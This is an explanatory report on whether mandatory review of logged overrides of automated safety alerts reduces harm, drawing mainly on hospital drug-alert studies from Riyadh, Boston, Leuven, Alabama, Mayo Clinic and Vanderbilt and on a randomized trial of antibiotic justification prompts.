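# Does mandatory review of logged overrides of automated safety alerts change outcomes?

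## What an override log is and how reviewing it could prevent harm

An override log records when people went ahead despite an automated safety warning, or alert. Hospitals, trucking companies, banks and child-protection agencies all keep such logs. An alert can concern an action that a person is about to take or has just taken. A log entry usually shows who overrode the alert, when, and which alert it was. It often also includes the reason the person gave, either picked from a list or typed in.

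Some organisations go further and require a second person to read the entries or approve the overrides. The assumption is that people act differently when they expect someone to read their entries, or that the reader will correct problems. Keeping a log doesn't ensure either, since it can go unread for years. The same issue now arises with software agents (programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions themselves), which can also proceed despite a warning.

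### One override from start to finish

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) describes how alerts are handled at King Saud University Medical City, an academic centre with two hospitals in Riyadh. When a physician enters a drug order, software compares it with the patient's record and medication list. An alert appears if the order matches one of the software's rules, for example because the drug duplicates one the patient already takes or the dose is outside the usual range. The physician can cancel the order, modify it, or override the alert by proceeding with the order unchanged. After an override, the software requires the physician to choose a reason from a pull-down list and shows a prompt for free text.

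All the alerts in Riyadh were soft alerts, which the user can dismiss to go ahead. A hard stop blocks the action, and the user cannot dismiss it. But writers use "hard stop" loosely. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, the term includes blocks that lift once the user has consulted a pharmacist or a specialist. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, it covers any prompt that a prescriber must answer before moving on. The important difference is whether the user can lift the block alone, so a prompt that takes only one click to answer is effectively a soft alert.

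The stored reason can contain very little information. The Riyadh list included the option "No Overridden Reason Selected", which accounted for 37.7 percent of the overrides. Another 43.3 percent carried the reason "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that an override took place. Hardly anyone typed anything, and 68 percent of the 13,461 free-text entries were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh". So for about four in five overrides, a reader of that log would learn nothing about why the physician went ahead. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* that some systems never ask for a reason.

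In the United States, a federal certification criterion for health software, *Decision support interventions* (2025), requires the record to include at least the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and, "if applicable", the user's feedback. A limited set of people must be able to export it. The official explainer, *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), adds that the "action taken" will probably depend on what the alert is for, so entries from two different alerts may not be comparable. The criterion covers what the software can do, and the hospital decides whether anyone opens the export.

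An override log can be reviewed in two ways. In retrospective review, someone other than the person who overrode the alert reads the log afterwards, perhaps the next morning or the next quarter. A committee that checks a monthly spreadsheet is one example. In sign-off, a second person records an approval, either before the override takes effect or soon after, as when a pharmacist must agree before the drug reaches the ward.

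### Four routes from reading to less harm

Deterrence can work before anyone reads the log, because a physician who expects a colleague to review an override may think longer before dismissing an alert. For this to work, the log must identify the physician, the physician must know about the review when deciding, and the chance of being reviewed and facing some consequence must be large enough to notice. The reviewer can be slow and need not be very good. The weakness is that deterrence discourages whatever the reviewer sees, so if the reviewer sees only overrides, the easiest course for physicians is to override less, whether or not the alert is right.

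In correction, a reviewer judges an override wrong and tells the person who made it, who decides differently next time. Here too, the reviewer must know who made the override. The reviewer also needs clinical expertise, since people can learn the wrong lesson from mistaken feedback. The speed of feedback matters somewhat, because people forget the details of routine decisions. Correction also depends on the same person facing the situation again.

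Repair means changing the alert itself. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*. If clinicians who prescribe high-dose opioids after surgery keep choosing "Benefits outweigh risks", the health system may adjust the alert's threshold for short-term surgical pain and give clinicians more guidance. Repair doesn't require identifying the clinicians, and a delay of some weeks does little damage. It does require override reasons that mean the same thing in every entry, and a person with authority to change the alert.

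Finding faulty alerts seems easier than getting them changed, because a few alerts produce many of the overrides. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that 11 of about 1,500 alerts at Mayo Clinic produced nearly half of all overrides, excluding drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where a team meets monthly to review alerts that users accept 1 percent of the time or less. The committees that had originally recommended those alerts were reluctant to change or drop them. The reviews therefore fix very little, and only zero to two of the thousands of alerts are removed each month.

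Review can help the patient named in the entry only through interception, in which a reviewer undoes the override before it does harm, for instance by ringing the ward to stop a dose. The reviewer needs the authority to stop the action and, above all, must act in time. The time available depends on the hazard, so a pharmacist may have hours where a trading desk has seconds. Someone also has to read every override, because any that go unread take effect. A hospital employee quoted in *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* described something close to interception, with pharmacists looking again at many alerts as they verify medications, so that "there may not be many actual incidents". The employee gave no figures.

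Interception also has drawbacks. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a near hard stop that caused clinically important delays to treatment, and a late sign-off could do the same. People who must approve many requests may also stop reading them. This approval fatigue is similar to alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that did not matter.

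### Override rate, appropriateness and harm

The override rate is the share of alerts that users override. Software can easily compute it from the log, and researchers rely on it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported an override rate, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

Even this number depends on what counts as an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, because many physicians accepted an alert and then prescribed the same drug again. Physicians may also accept an alert without completing the order it suggests. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerned blood-pressure treatment in kidney disease,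 physicians who placed the alert's prechecked order went on to sign it only about a third of the time.

The rate also depends on how many alerts fire. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* reports that weekly firings of one alert rose from 12,872 to 42,527 after a redesign. Users clicked through to the suggested activity 0.67 times per patient both before and after, but the response per alert fell from more than one click for every two firings to about one for every seven.

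Invented numbers make the ambiguity plainer. Suppose a hospital's software fires 1,000 alerts in a month and physicians override 900 of them, 180 wrongly. (A rate of 90 percent is high but realistic; published figures for drug safety alerts run from 49 to 96 percent.) The hospital introduces a review, and the rate drops to 80 percent. At least three different things could have happened:

| What changed (invented numbers) | Alerts | Overrides | Override rate | Wrong overrides | Sound orders newly dropped |
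|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 180 | – |
| Physicians heed 100 alerts that they used to override wrongly | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80 | 0 |
| Physicians drop 100 sound orders to stay out of the log | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 180 | 100 |
| The hospital switches off 500 alerts that physicians always overrode, and rightly | 500 | 400 | 80% | 180 | 0 |

Decisions improved in one case, got worse in another, and stayed the same in the third, where the only change was fewer alerts. The override rate does not show which of these happened.

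Appropriateness is a more relevant measure. An override is appropriate if expert reviewers judge it correct for the case, which takes labour to determine. In Riyadh, two assessors independently judged 307 overrides against criteria for each type of alert, consulting the patient's record, and then settled their differences by discussion. They found 79.5 percent appropriate. In a pilot, their agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two reviewers of 300 overrides in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reached 0.93. Agreement was imperfect in both studies, so some verdicts depend on the reviewer.

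They also depend on which cases are chosen. The Riyadh sample had similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicate-drug alerts made up about four fifths of all overrides. Weighting each type by its share of all overrides raises the share judged appropriate to roughly 87 percent. That share can also be misleading in the same way as the override rate. In the table's last row, it falls from 80 percent to 55 percent because the hospital has removed 500 correct overrides from the count, although no physician has decided anything differently. Counting wrong overrides per patient or per order avoids this problem.

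Harm means an injured patient, a crash or lost money. It is the outcome that matters most, but studies least often settle whether it has changed, because many wrong overrides injure nobody and patients are harmed for many other reasons. A change in behaviour doesn't prove a change in harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, says that alerts may improve adherence to recommended treatment but "have yet to improve clinical outcomes".

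### What a reader of one entry in twenty sees

Few organisations could have an expert read 900 overrides a month with the patient's record open. Suppose the hospital in the invented example has someone read a random 5 percent, or 45 overrides. About 9 of those will be wrong, and about 171 other wrong overrides will go unread that month.

Reviewing a sample of 1 override in 20 is nearly useless for interception, since even a reviewer who reads instantly and never errs would miss 19 in 20 wrong overrides. If 10 of the 180 wrong overrides were life-threatening, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about 60 percent. The sample is little better for correction, because it includes only one or two overrides for each of the 30 physicians, which is too few to tell a careless prescriber from an unlucky one.

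The 45 entries are more useful for repair. If six of the nine wrong overrides come from the same confusingly worded alert, the reviewer has good reason to suspect that alert and can pull every entry for it. Deterrence depends less on the sample itself than on what physicians believe about it and whether a one-in-twenty chance of review worries them.

The sample is also an unreliable measure of progress. If 20 percent of overrides are wrong, chance alone will put the number of wrong ones in the sample between about 4 and about 14 in most months, so a fall from nine to six does not show improvement. A sample of overrides, however large, also leaves out the 100 alerts that physicians obeyed, so a reviewer who reads only the log will never see a sound order that a physician dropped in response to an alert.

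### What a fair comparison requires

Comparing the months before and after a review began is a poor test of its effect, partly because alerts and staff change in the meantime. At Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no fault in the alert's logic and no change to the software. But the organisation had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time, and at the site with most of the overrides, high turnover meant that many nurses were new. If the hospital had started a review that spring, the review would have appeared to make things worse, whereas any decline after a review started at the peak would have looked like success.

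Mandatory review probably often starts when errors are at a peak, because scrutiny tends to follow an incident. A ward that averages four serious drug errors a year might have nine in a bad year and respond with mandatory review. It might have four again the next year, but it would very likely have had about four without the review, since an unusually bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

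A fair test therefore compares wards with and without review over the same period. The hospital gives every ward the same alerts and log, and randomly chooses half the wards to have their overrides reviewed. Randomizing whole wards works better than randomizing individual physicians, because physicians share feedback with colleagues. The people who judge appropriateness should not know which wards had the review, and they should assess obeyed alerts as well as overrides. The hospital should count harm per patient. A controlled comparison in trucking had roughly this design, testing warnings alone against warnings that a supervisor then reviewed.

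When a reviewer gets an alert fixed, the fix normally reaches every ward that uses the software, including the comparison wards. This shrinks the difference between the groups even though the review helped. To test whether review helps by getting alerts fixed, a study has to assign whole hospitals to review or no review, or assign some alerts to review and leave others unreviewed.

When and where an effect appears can also help show which route produced it. Deterrence should appear as soon as staff hear about the review, and correction only among people who have had feedback. Repair should change the alerts themselves. Interception could reduce harm without changing the override rate, so anyone who tracked only that rate would wrongly conclude that the review had failed.

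## Hospital drug alerts: what the override records show and who uses them

Many false drug alerts arise because the software compares new orders too loosely with the patient's record. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the matching rules for allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. The software warns the physician when the ordered drug exactly matches a recorded allergy. It also warns when the two drugs only share a class, such as codeine and morphine, or a broad allergen group, such as the diuretic furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim. Only 9.7 percent of the hospital's 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023 were exact matches.

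An interaction alert depends on a list of drug pairs that are risky together. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied Boston primary care practices whose list had about 5,000 rules in three levels. The most dangerous pairs triggered a hard stop, and the prescriber could not proceed without discontinuing the interacting drug. Pairs likely to cause serious injury triggered a soft alert, which the prescriber could override by choosing a reason. Less serious pairs produced a notice that did not interrupt the order.

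The software also needs a rule for when two drugs count as taken together. At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, it searches the seven days before and after the new order, as Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. A physician who correctly stops one blood thinner before starting another therefore gets a warning about prescribing both.

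Kidney alerts compare the drug with a measure of the patient's kidney function. One order can trigger several alerts. In Riyadh, a physician who wanted nine milligrams of warfarin might have to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger a dose alert and several duplicate-drug alerts. Alsaidan and colleagues counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that physicians there ordered for inpatients.

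The log entries that Slight and colleagues downloaded identified the patient, both drugs, the date, the practice, the prescriber and the stated reason. Hospitals differ in what they require for an override. Leuven requires a typed reason and a password for the most severe interactions. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, only allergy alerts required a reason, and prescribers volunteered one for 28 percent of the interaction overrides that researchers examined. None of these entries records whether the patient received the drug or came to harm, so a reviewer has to open the patient's chart to find out.

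### How often prescribers were right to override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent.

Nanji and colleagues carried out two of the larger studies. In one, outpatient prescribers overrode 52.6 percent of 157,483 alerts over three years, and reviewers judged 53 percent of the overrides appropriate. In the other, physicians treating inpatients at a teaching hospital overrode 73.3 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60 percent of the overrides were appropriate. Poly and colleagues give a much lower override rate for the inpatient study, 46.2 percent, which probably covers all six alert types they list for it.

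In the Boston intensive care units, prescribers overrode 88.5 percent of 24,231 alerts. Two clinical pharmacists independently reviewed 2,448 overrides from between July 2016 and April 2017 against written criteria for each alert type and judged 81.6 percent appropriate.

These averages combine alerts of very different quality. Poly and colleagues give the share of appropriate overrides by alert type:

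| Alert type | Outpatients (Nanji and colleagues) | Inpatients (Nanji and colleagues) | Intensive care, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Interaction | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | – |
| Dose | – | – | 43.9% |
| Kidney function | 12% | – | 87.5% |
| Patient's age | 39% | – | 14.3% |

(The intensive care figures for dose and age rest on only 41 and 21 overrides.)

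Overriding a kidney alert was usually a mistake in outpatient care but usually the right decision in intensive care. About half of the kidney alerts that intensive care prescribers overrode concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. A hospital that treated every overridden kidney alert as a likely mistake would therefore misjudge most of the overrides in intensive care.

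The reviewers' criteria also matter, perhaps more than the setting. Slight and colleagues found 68.2 percent of interaction overrides appropriate in primary care, against 12 percent for outpatients in the table. Both studies covered 2009 to 2011, and in both prescribers overrode 60.2 percent of interaction alerts, so the two teams were almost certainly sampling the same log. Sampling doesn't easily explain the gap. Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, which should have made their result worse, if anything. (The 12 percent could be a copying error, since the table has the same figure for kidney alerts.)

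Different criteria could explain much of it. Slight and colleagues first asked whether the drug pair itself was acceptable, and rejected pairs such as sildenafil and nitroglycerin, which together can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. That left 338 of the 496 overrides, which gives the 68.2 percent. They then checked the charts and found that in 214 cases the prescriber had followed through on the stated reason, for example by ordering a blood test. If an override had to meet both criteria to count as appropriate, the share would fall to 43 percent.

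The same problem appears with this health system's alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that reviewers judged 29.4 percent of 289 overrides appropriate, more than twice the share in the table.

Within each study, the reviewers mostly agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 in the intensive care study. But two people who apply the same written criteria will tend to agree even if the criteria are poor. A hospital that introduces mandatory review has to write its own criteria, and its share of "wrong" overrides will depend heavily on them.

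### Why the link with injury doesn't show that review would help

Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for adverse drug events (injuries from a drug), and all five found them more common after inappropriate overrides. In one of the five, the intensive care study, patients received the drug after 1,636 overrides. Reviewers who did not know which overrides were inappropriate found 56 possible or definite adverse events. There were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of organ failure, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14, 95 percent confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

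The data don't show that a reviewer who caught the inappropriate overrides could prevent most of these injuries.

Most of the events followed overrides that the reviewers had judged appropriate. The published rates imply that about 13 of the 56 events followed inappropriate overrides, so a reviewer who caught every inappropriate override in time would have missed roughly three quarters of the events. The risk per override was much lower for appropriate overrides, but there were far more of them. Even if catching an inappropriate override always prevented any event that would have followed, the reviewer would have had to read about 190 overrides for each event prevented.

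Part of the sixfold difference may also come from overlap between the criteria for an inappropriate override and the definition of an adverse event. Many of the alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QTc interval, a measurement of the heart's electrical cycle that can signal a risk of dangerous rhythms. The criteria for judging an override included the patient's QTc before treatment. A QTc above 500 milliseconds afterwards counted as an adverse event, and QTc prolongation accounted for 36 of the 50 events that reviewers classed as serious. So a patient with a long QTc on arrival was more likely to be in the "inappropriate" group and also more likely to have an "event", even if the drug had no effect. The only patient with a life-threatening event had a QTc of 535 milliseconds on admission. Adjusting for age, sex and organ failure doesn't remove this overlap.

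The cause of most events was also uncertain. Reviewers classed only four of the 56 as definite, meaning that only the drug could have caused the harm. The others could have had another cause. For example, the illness itself could have caused a patient's delirium.

Finally, the comparison leaves out what would have happened to the patient without the drug. Haloperidol, a sedating antipsychotic, appeared most often in the interaction overrides. If a reviewer stops the haloperidol, an agitated patient still needs treatment, and the substitute may be safer or carry risks of its own. Only a comparison between patients with and without review could show whether review prevents injuries.

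### What stated reasons are worth

The reasons prescribers most often give for overriding an alert are promises to take a recommended action. In the sample that Slight and colleagues examined, prescribers chose "Will monitor as recommended" for 43.9 percent of overrides and "Will adjust dose as recommended" for 16.9 percent. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that the same two reasons were the most common at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, at 33 and 27.1 percent.

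Prescribers often didn't keep these promises. Slight and colleagues set a deadline for each kind of test, such as three days for patients on methotrexate and three weeks for the clotting test that warfarin requires. Among 121 otherwise appropriate overrides with a promise to monitor, they found the monitoring in only 43 charts (35.5 percent), even though the software offered to order follow-up tests at the time of the override. Prescribers did better with doses, making the promised adjustment in 21 of 35 cases. Staff physicians, though more experienced, followed through on their stated reasons less than half the time, while the other prescribers did so about three quarters of the time.

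A reviewer who reads the log the next morning can't tell whether a promised test will be done, because it may not be due for weeks. The reviewer would have to return to the chart after the deadline, or the software would have to check for the test and flag the patients who never had it.

Some reasons are false when the prescriber enters them. In Leuven, physicians who overrode an alert about two blood thinners usually typed that the patient was not taking both at once. Pharmacists checked 8,159 overrides of these alerts and found 88 patients with active prescriptions for both, a combination that carries a high risk of major bleeding. The physicians had given the same explanation for those 88, so a reviewer who read only the typed reasons would have missed them. Van De Sijpe and colleagues take this as a strong sign of alert fatigue, because the explanation had been true so often that physicians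 apparently stopped checking it.

A reviewer might also make the opposite mistake and treat a justified override as careless because the prescriber didn't explain it. In the Boston primary care practices, prescribers chose "Other" without explanation for 80 of the 496 overrides, but Slight and colleagues found a possible justification in the chart for 70 of those 80. Most often, the patient had taken the two drugs together before.

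Other reasons have little to do with the alert. At the Alabama hospital, the most common reason for overriding an allergy alert, at 42.8 percent, mentioned an interaction instead of an allergy: "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Physicians there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

Reasons that criticise the alert are more useful for fixing it. Poly and colleagues list "inaccurate warning" among the reasons prescribers gave for overriding dose alerts. One such entry is weak evidence, since the prescriber may be mistaken or in a hurry. If many prescribers choose it for the same alert, the hospital should check the alert's rule.

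But an alert can be faulty even when few physicians report a problem. The Alabama list included the option "Allergy information not correct", which physicians chose 469 times in a year, for 0.4 percent of overrides. Yet 52 percent of all the allergy alerts concerned patients who had received the very same drug after the allergy was recorded. Many of those allergy entries were probably wrong or out of date, and hardly anyone used the override to report it.

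### Pharmacists who read the overrides every day

The Leuven hospital has tried reviewing overrides while there is still time to act. Every day except Sunday, trained pharmacists check prescriptions that the software flags as possibly inappropriate, including those for which a physician overrode one of the most severe interaction alerts. They read the physician's explanation, look at the patient's record and write a recommendation there if they disagree. They also telephone the physician if the risk is severe. The whole service, which covers other prescribing problems too, takes half a full-time post.

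Between January 2019 and January 2021, physicians overrode 33,888 of these alerts, and pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides. Part of the gap may be because the service mutes an alert for a patient for 14 days after a pharmacist reviews its override. The pharmacists recommended a change in 453 cases, or 3.2 percent of those they reviewed, and physicians accepted 79.2 percent of the recommendations. Pharmacists therefore reviewed about 40 overrides for each accepted recommendation.

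How often pharmacists objected to an override depended strongly on the drugs. They objected to 12.6 percent of the overrides that combined certain statins with certain antibiotics, but to only about 1 percent of those that combined blood thinners. Reviewing the blood-thinner overrides made up 57 percent of the workload, but it was also how pharmacists found the 88 patients at high risk of bleeding, and physicians accepted every recommendation for those patients. Narrowing the alert's 14-day window would save more work than ending that review and lose less, because it would remove the false alarms and leave the real double prescriptions.

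Because pharmacists did not intervene in 96.8 percent of the overrides, Van De Sijpe and colleagues infer that those overrides were appropriate. This estimate is probably too high. They acknowledge that a physician may override an alert and then stop one of the drugs or order an electrocardiogram before the pharmacist reviews the case. The pharmacist then has nothing to correct, even though the alert was right.

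This is good evidence that reviewers can find dangerous overrides and get many of them changed, but much weaker evidence that doing so prevents injuries. The study had no comparison group, so a nurse or another pharmacist might have caught some of the same errors anyway, and the researchers did not count bleeds or other harm. The reviewers were pharmacists with time set aside for the work and access to the full record, so a manager who skims a monthly spreadsheet would probably not do as well.

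### Repairing alerts from the log

Other hospitals have used override records to fix the alerts. At Partners HealthCare, the Boston health system that includes Brigham and Women's, this began by accident when a student researcher reading override comments noticed that some were angry. Clinicians had been typing complaints such as "you are stupid" into a field meant for audits, and nobody was passing these on to the people who maintained the alerts.

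Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then checked whether the angry users' complaints were justified. They took the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments, sampled up to 50 comments for each, and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as improvable, which together made up 26.6 percent of all the rules that had fired. The threshold for "broken" was low, since one alert that contradicted the rule's stated logic was enough. On the other hand, the comments could not reveal alerts that failed to fire, because users can't comment on an alert they never saw.

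One broken rule warned that patients on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. It misfired if the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (the blood cells in the sample had burst) instead of a number. After the team fixed the rule, the alert fired 474 times a week, down from 977. Another rule reminded clinicians to check blood levels of cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, even in patients who used it only as eye drops. The team corrected this rule too, but the number of alerts barely changed, so alert counts alone would not reveal that repair.

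Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to choose which comments to read first. The share of alerts that drew a comment did not help identify faulty rules. A simple list of words and punctuation that suggest annoyance worked better. Sixteen of the 20 rules it ranked highest were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random choice of 20. A statistical classifier found 17 but took much more work to build. The organisation decided to read every comment, since they average only 25 characters. The team that maintains the alerts now gets a daily email with all comments from the past 24 hours and the angry ones highlighted.

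Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville went further and recruited clinicians to fix alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme, called Clickbusters. Volunteers each chose one or more alerts and followed ten steps. They examined how often users accepted the alert, read override comments, reviewed a sample of cases in which users had ignored it, and checked the medical evidence. They then proposed a change, discussed it with the clinicians concerned, tested it and monitored the result. Participants earned points, and the winners received gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy.

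In two rounds in 2020, 24 volunteers reviewed 84 of Vanderbilt's 419 alerts. They turned off 10, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged. They worked with the hospital's existing committees, which generally approved their changes quickly.

McCoy and colleagues report that the programme cut alerts by 71,227 a week, or about 15 percent. More than half of this reduction came from switching off one unnecessary alert about chronic care. Most of the alerts at Vanderbilt did not interrupt anyone. Vanderbilt University Medical Center described all 71,227 as interruptive in its news release *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022), but only 42,982 interruptive alerts a week had fired before the programme began. The benefit to clinicians was therefore smaller than the 71,227 figure suggests.

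The first round also coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when alert numbers were changing for other reasons. McCoy and colleagues used the unmodified alerts as a comparison. If the unmodified alerts fell by 20 percent, the researchers credited the programme with only 80 percent of the drop in the modified alerts. This is better than a plain before-and-after count, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of the other changes. If a modified alert went from 1,000 firings a week to 800 while the unmodified alerts also fell by 20 percent, the modification achieved nothing, but it would still be credited with 160 fewer alerts a week. This error doesn't arise for alerts that the hospital switched off, including the large one about chronic care.

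Nobody measured whether patients were safer. Showing clinicians fewer useless alerts could plausibly help patients by leading clinicians to pay more attention to the rest. But McCoy and colleagues counted how often alerts fired and did not test whether clinicians wrongly overrode fewer of the alerts that remained. The scoring system also gave more points for work on alerts that fired often, so fixing a dangerous fault in a rare alert would have earned fewer.

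Some faults are in the alert's design, and feedback to staff would not fix them. Al Wahsh and colleagues describe an alert that prompts nurses at Mayo Clinic to request a suicide assessment. It appears for any diagnosis such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list, even if the patient is in hospital for something else, and it offers the nurse no action to take. Reviewers would make matters worse by telling nurses to override this alert less often.

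Physicians at the Alabama hospital overrode 98.9 percent of allergy alerts. The rate was hardly lower, at 98.5 percent, when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, and it was practically the same whether or not the patient had received the drug before. Because the override rate could not be used to identify false alerts, Masud and colleagues turned to the hospital's records of drugs given. In 70 percent of alerts, the patient had already received the drug in question. They suggest that the hospital could potentially suppress between 52 and 70 percent of its allergy alerts safely.

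The lower figure is easier to defend because it includes only patients who received the drug after the allergy went on record, which suggests that they tolerated it. The higher figure also includes patients whose only recorded doces came before the allergy entry, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction. Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that patients had no reaction when they took the drug again, and the researchers did not count reactions. They also point out that physicians may be overriding everything out of habit, in which case a repeated prescription is poor evidence that the drug is safe. No one has yet tested the suppression on patients.

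### Feedback to individual prescribers

Mandatory review often means telling individual physicians about their own overrides, and the evidence is thinnest for this practice. A brief search found no trial in which prescribers received such feedback, and no trial of any kind of override review in hospital prescribing with patient harm as the outcome. Researchers have run trials of a different measure, requiring physicians to write a justification before they can override an alert.

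The closest study of individual feedback is *Evaluation of a drug-drug interaction* (Armstrong, Wang and colleagues, 2013), conducted with a company that manages prescription benefits. Soon after one of their patients was prescribed two interacting drugs, prescribers received a fax with a summary of the evidence and advice on what to do. The prescription triggered the fax, whether or not the prescriber had overridden an alert. The researchers used pharmacy claims to see whether the prescription changed, but did not measure injuries.

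A trial of feedback on overrides seems feasible, partly because a few prescribers account for many of the alerts. In the study of kidney alerts among outpatients, 40 of 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5 percent of them. But inappropriate overrides are not confined to a few careless people. In the study by Slight and colleagues, 37 of the 62 frequent overriders had made at least three inappropriate overrides in a sample of eight.

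The nearest general evidence is the Cochrane systematic review of audit and feedback, updated in 2025. It combines trials in which health professionals received a summary of their own performance. Such feedback has tended to improve practice modestly on average, with wide variation between trials. That gives some reason to expect an effect on overrides, but it doesn't settle what the feedback should contain. Many audits measure a clearly desirable behaviour, such as giving a recommended vaccine, whereas whether a physician should override an alert depends on the case. A physician who learns only that her override rate is above average can lower it by obeying false alerts, so useful feedback would have to tell her which of her overrides were wrong. That requires the same slow chart reviews and disputed criteria as the studies of appropriateness.

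## Making doctors write down why they went ahead

To require a written justification, a hospital only has to add a text field to its software. Many of the entries in drug-alert logs are meaningless or false, which suggests that the requirement achieves very little. But a randomized trial of antibiotic prescribing found that it changed what doctors did.

### The antibiotic trial

*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of ways to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for adults with influenza, acute bronchitis or a nonspecific upper respiratory infection such as a cold, none of which normally needs an antibiotic. The trial recruited 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Its protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, notes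 that most earlier efforts assumed doctors didn't know the guidelines. If doctors do know them, more teaching will have little effect, and social pressure may work better.

The researchers tested three interventions. In the first, accountable justification, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses saw a prompt for a free-text reason, with a notice that the reason would appear in the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". If the clinician typed nothing, "no justification given" would appear instead. Cancelling the order avoided the note. The prompt was a soft alert because any text was enough to get past it.

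The second intervention displayed alternative, non-antibiotic treatments. The third, peer comparison, was a monthly email that compared each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with those of the clinicians with the lowest rates.

The researchers randomized whole practices to receive none, one, two or all three of the interventions. This made eight combinations, with about six practices in each, so the estimate for any one intervention has to be adjusted for the others. Every clinician, including those in the control practices, first received education on the prescribing guidelines. The interventions then ran for 18 months.

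| Intervention | Antibiotic rate at the start | Rate at month 18 | Extra fall compared with control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (from a fall of 7.8 to a rise of 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

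Prescribing fell by 11 percentage points in the control practices, which had none of the three interventions, and by 18 points in the justification practices. About three fifths of the fall in the justification practices would probably have happened anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the prompt's effect.

Education and a general trend towards fewer antibiotics may each explain part of the fall in the control practices. The control clinicians also knew that researchers were studying their prescribing, which is a mild form of accountability. If that made them more careful, the seven-point difference measures the prompt's added effect on people who already feel observed, and it could understate the effect on people who don't.

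The same thing happened more dramatically in the pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. The antibiotic rate for these illnesses dropped from 24.7 to 5.2 percent in a year, but the researchers found no significant link between the drop and any of the interventions. A 2020 systematic review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, gives the pilot's result as an odds ratio of 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29. The pilot was too small to settle much, since that interval includes effects that would more than halve the odds of a prescription and effects that would double them. The review found only these two trials of justification prompts for antibiotics, both by the same research group.

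In the main trial, unlike in most studies of drug alerts, the diagnosis largely determines whether the prescription was right, so a fall in prescribing is a reasonable measure of better decisions.

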